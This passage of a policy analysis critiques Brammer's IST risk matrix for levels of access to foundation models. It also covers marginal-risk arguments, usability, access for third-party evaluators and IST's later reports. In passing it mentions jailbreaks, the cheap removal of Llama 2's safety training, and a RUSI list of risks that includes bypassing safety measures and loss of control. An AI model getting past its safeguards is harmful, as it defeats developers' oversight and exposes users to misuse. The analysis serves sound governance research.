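The best-supported part of Brammer's matrix is the line between Level 3 and Level 4, where users start running their own copy of the model. Five of the six risk ratings rise there, largely because the developer loses control. The finer distinctions depend more on the working group's judgement, and several of them fit badly with other parts of the report.

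### Problems within the matrix

Relying on expert judgement is reasonable when a subject is this new, and Brammer is open about doing it. But two features of her scale make the judgements hard to use. Its ends are labelled "relatively low" and "relatively high" without saying relative to what, so it's unclear whether a high rating for bias is as serious as one for malicious use. She also writes that unknowns amplify risk, which is defensible as a rule of caution but means that a rating can go up because the evidence is thin. For example, capability overhang gets a high rating for fully open models even though she calls its implications speculative, and a reader can't tell how much of that rating comes from the lack of evidence.

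The ratings for capability overhang also don't quite match Brammer's summary, where she says the risk increases with access. The rating is low-medium for a published paper but only low for both kinds of API. She weighs three factors: how likely an unexpected ability is to appear, whether it could lead to other harms, and whether the developer would catch it in time. The low API ratings depend mostly on the third. One of her own examples of overhang is a user getting ChatGPT to simulate a whole computer, so unexpected abilities clearly do appear in models that stay on the developer's servers. The low rating makes sense only if the developer can contain them.

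The drop partly results from how she built the scale. Each level is supposed to give outsiders more access than the one below, but Level 2 doesn't include Level 1. A developer can publish a paper about a model and also offer it through an API, and that model should carry the risks of both. If she had treated publication as a separate question, the overhang ratings would stay low up to Level 3 and then rise, much as the summary describes, and the ratings for a race to the bottom would no longer dip either.

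A different problem with that row is that it assumes a "winner takes all" market. Brammer lists protection against monopoly among the main benefits of openness. If she is right, freely available models make a single winner less likely, which weakens the assumption for the kinds of access she rates as riskiest. She also writes that an "all-out race" was already under way among leading laboratories. Most of them offered their best models through websites and APIs, a kind of access she rates as low risk. That rating is compatible with the race if the row measures only how much each kind of access adds to it, but then the rating is not evidence that a market of closed models is safe.

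Because the matrix leaves out benefits, it can't show which level a developer should choose. Taken alone, it would favour keeping nearly everything closed, since Level 0 has the lowest or joint-lowest rating in every row except bias. Adding rows for benefits wouldn't be enough to fix this. The four opportunities Brammer describes at most length are better cyber defence, faster science, economic development and improved quality of life. These are mainly benefits of AI in general, and many people could get them through an API.

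Brammer acknowledges that the matrix also leaves out release timing. A model that would have been alarming as the first of its kind may change little if a developer releases it after several equally capable ones.

### What release adds to existing dangers

Timing matters so much because of marginal risk, the risk that releasing a model adds beyond what people could already do without it. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues made this the central test for open models in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), published a few months after Brammer's report. They wanted anyone claiming that open models are dangerous to name a specific threat, establish how serious it already is and how well existing defences work, and then show what open models add. They concluded that research at the time was not enough to measure marginal risk for many kinds of misuse.

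Brammer's ratings mostly don't make this comparison. She lists bomb-making instructions among the things a jailbroken model might produce, but doesn't ask how much harder they would be to find with a search engine. Similarly, Llama 2's safety training was removed cheaply, but that doesn't show whether the resulting model helps a criminal do anything new. She comes closest at Level 1, where she considers what readers of a paper could have learned elsewhere. Applying that test to every level would have answered much of the objection.

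Evidence of marginal risk was still scarce the following year. Bommasani told Tech Brew (2024) in October that he had seen nothing that materially strengthened the case for biological threats, though researchers were watching the area closely. He added that people who test models for misuse have to think like an attacker, but have limited ability to predict how malicious actors behave. That limitation means they may also miss real dangers. The interview is more than two years old, and models have become far more capable since.

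Brammer could best reply that a release can't be undone and that the developer may never learn of the harm that follows. Waiting for proof of marginal risk could therefore leave it too late to act. The marginal test could also miss a large increase in risk that builds up through many small ones, because each release raises the baseline for the next.

The marginal-risk argument shows that a "high" rating doesn't measure added harm, and that a regulator would need more than that rating before banning a particular release. Irreversibility is a good argument for testing models thoroughly before releasing their weights, because a developer can release a withheld model later but can't recall a released one. That argument is much weaker for a model no more capable than those already in circulation, because withholding it would give very little protection.

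The practical importance of the distinction depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones. As of December 2026, the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by some months, so an ability available only through an API today will probably be downloadable fairly soon, perhaps from a different developer. Brammer's low ratings for API access may hold indefinitely for a particular model, but restricting that model to an API protects against its abilities only for a while, which gives defenders time to prepare.

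### Who can use a released model

Irene Solaiman, whose earlier work supplied much of Brammer's scale, has since argued that release is too narrow a subject. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) distinguish whether a component is available from whether people can use it. They divide usable access into resourcing (the necessary hardware and money), technical usability (such as interfaces and the ability to adapt a model) and utility (qualities such as the languages a model handles).

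Their cost estimates are now old, but they show that a downloadable model can still be expensive to run, and that the cost of using one varies widely. Running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, one of the strongest downloadable models of early 2025, took at least eight specialised chips at about $25,000 each, or $200,000 before the cost of servers. DeepSeek v3 needed about $256,000 worth of chips. But anyone could use DeepSeek v3 through an API for $1.10 per million tokens (word fragments) of output, compared with $15 for Anthropic's closed Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A much smaller model derived from DeepSeek's work could run on a personal computer.

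Brammer had noticed some of this, and her bias ratings for downloadable models account for hardware costs. But she gives one rating for all models at a level, and the work of Solaiman and colleagues implies that two models at Level 5 could pose quite different risks. A closed model with a simple chat window may be more useful to an unskilled criminal than weights that need a lot of hardware to run, so for that user the order of the levels might even reverse.

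Outside hosting is even harder to place on her scale. Companies other than the developer run downloadable models on their own servers and sell access. Their customers get something like Level 2, but the host controls the filters and logs, and the developer may see nothing. A policy based on the seven levels would probably need to cover these hosts as well as developers and users. *Beyond Release* shows what a better matrix would need to include, but it doesn't offer risk ratings of its own.

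### Access for outside evaluators

By 2026, some of the research on access had moved from the public to the specialists who test models for developers. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, produced an "Access–Risk Matrix" for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank. It sets six types of access, from sending queries to inspecting a model's internals, training data and computing infrastructure, against seven security risks:

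- model theft;
- capability reconstruction;
- model manipulation;
- jailbreaking or bypassing safety measures;
- accidental exposure;
- credential compromise;
- access persistence.

It draws on three workshops in late 2025 and consultations with individual experts, 39 people in all. They included Markus Anderljung, who had also contributed to Brammer's report. Google supported the project.

The format is similar to Brammer's, but the question is narrower. Hurel and colleagues cover only closed models and ask mainly how a developer can give evaluators access without losing control of its technology. Their ratings are also expert judgements, which they call indicative. They go further than Brammer on remedies, matching safeguards to each category of risk and assigning responsibility for them to the developer, the evaluator or both.

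Their work also shows a limit of using a single scale. A developer can offer the public a query API while letting a trusted evaluator examine the weights, so one model can be at different levels for different people. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* similarly separates access for governments, independent evaluators and cyber defenders, because each needs it for a different purpose. Brammer's scale accounts for who receives a model only through the gate at Level 4.

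Too little access can also be a risk. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, warn that evaluators often have limited access, information and time, which makes their findings less reliable. They add that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means. In Brammer's matrix, bias is the only risk for which outside scrutiny lowers a rating. Evaluators with deeper access might also find dangerous abilities before release, which would lower the risk of capability overhang. After a May event on the subject, RUSI's *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance* reported that access and risk still had no shared working definitions.

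### Press coverage and funding

IST released Brammer's report on 13 December 2023, and two specialist news sites covered it that month. Nihill summarised it for CyberScoop in *Open access to AI foundational models poses various security and compliance risks*. She credited IST without naming Brammer, and gave the risk of malicious use through a modular API as low-medium, although it is medium in the report's text. Mitchell (2023) covered the report for Inside Cybersecurity in *Tech security group examines risks from increased access to AI foundation models*, and named Brammer as the person who prepared it.

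The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, a philanthropy that funds AI and data science projects, paid for much of the work. Its partnership with IST predates the report (Institute for Security and Technology, *IST advances Applied Trust and Safety work in partnership with the Patrick*, 2022), so the first funding was not a response to Brammer's findings. In February 2024, the foundation's director of strategic grants said the initiative had already made "important contributions" to a common understanding of risk (Institute for Security and Technology, *Announcing New Philanthropic Support for IST’s AI Foundation Model Access Initiative*, 2024). Praise from a funder is weak evidence of influence, though the foundation renewed its support in March 2025.

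The report also contributed indirectly to policy work. That same month, IST commented on draft guidelines from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, on preventing the misuse of powerful models. Its comments, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), drew on later reports that had built on Brammer's, including the one on malicious use. This doesn't mean that NIST adopted the comments.

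### IST's later reports

Brammer left open which measures would reduce risk most effectively. IST's working group took up the question in January 2024, and Louie Kangeter published the results that June in *A Lifecycle Approach to AI Risk Reduction*. He thanks five people by name as contributors and editors, including Brammer.

Kangeter divides the life of an AI system into seven stages, from data collection to monitoring and maintenance, and assigns measures against malicious use to each. They include security standards to prevent the theft of models, rewards for people who find flaws, and legal protection for whistleblowers. He accepts that restrictions on use are much harder to enforce for fully open models, so measures taken during development matter more for them. He also advises against adding superficial measures where no effective one exists. The measures are the working group's recommendations,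 and he doesn't estimate how much each would reduce the risk, so they only partly answer Brammer's question.

Brammer had also set aside the question of whether AI helps cyber attackers or defenders more, and promised that IST would study it separately. Tang, Saade and Kelly (2024) did so in *The Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Cybersecurity*, published that October with funding from Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm. They surveyed and interviewed people in the industry and concluded that AI gave defenders a significant advantage in the near term. They found that it made both sides faster and more thorough but was not yet giving attackers new capabilities. This suggests that Brammer's malicious-use ratings, which count only what attackers gain, could overstate the net harm in cybersecurity. However, AI has since become much better at finding and exploiting software flaws,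 so the 2024 conclusion may no longer hold. The other half of what Brammer had set aside concerned levels of access, which none of the 2024 report's five main findings covers.

IST next examined compliance failures. In *Navigating AI Compliance, Part 1*, Tkeshelashvili and Saade (2024) start from Brammer's six risks and cite her report, but don't list her among their contributors. They studied eleven failures in other industries, including the Boeing 737 MAX crashes and the collapse of Lehman Brothers, and sorted the causes into three types. Institutional failures begin when executives don't commit to compliance, procedural failures begin when a company's policies don't match its procedures or training, and performance failures begin when a person or automated system doesn't do what it should.

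These findings cast doubt on one row of Brammer's table. She rates compliance failure as low at Levels 0 to 3 because the developer enforces the rules, but in many of these cases the organisation responsible for compliance itself failed. Theranos, for example, made false claims about its blood tests and broke laboratory regulations while keeping full control of its technology. The low ratings are more plausible if they refer only to users breaking a developer's rules. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Navigating AI Compliance, Part 2*, which Tkeshelashvili and Saade published in March 2025, proposes 39 remedies, 22 technical and 17 policy-based. Many, such as mandatory staff training and better data management, are aimed at the organisations that build or deploy AI.

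With renewed funding from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, IST planned to study what happens when people are no longer involved in decisions made by AI systems, including agents that act on their own. Mariami Tkeshelashvili was to lead this phase, according to IST's *Patrick J. McGovern Foundation Renews Commitment to Supporting IST’s AI Risk Reduction* (2025). In February 2026, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly's *AI Loss of Control Risk* addressed a closely related danger, loss of control, which Brammer had included under taking the human out of the loop.
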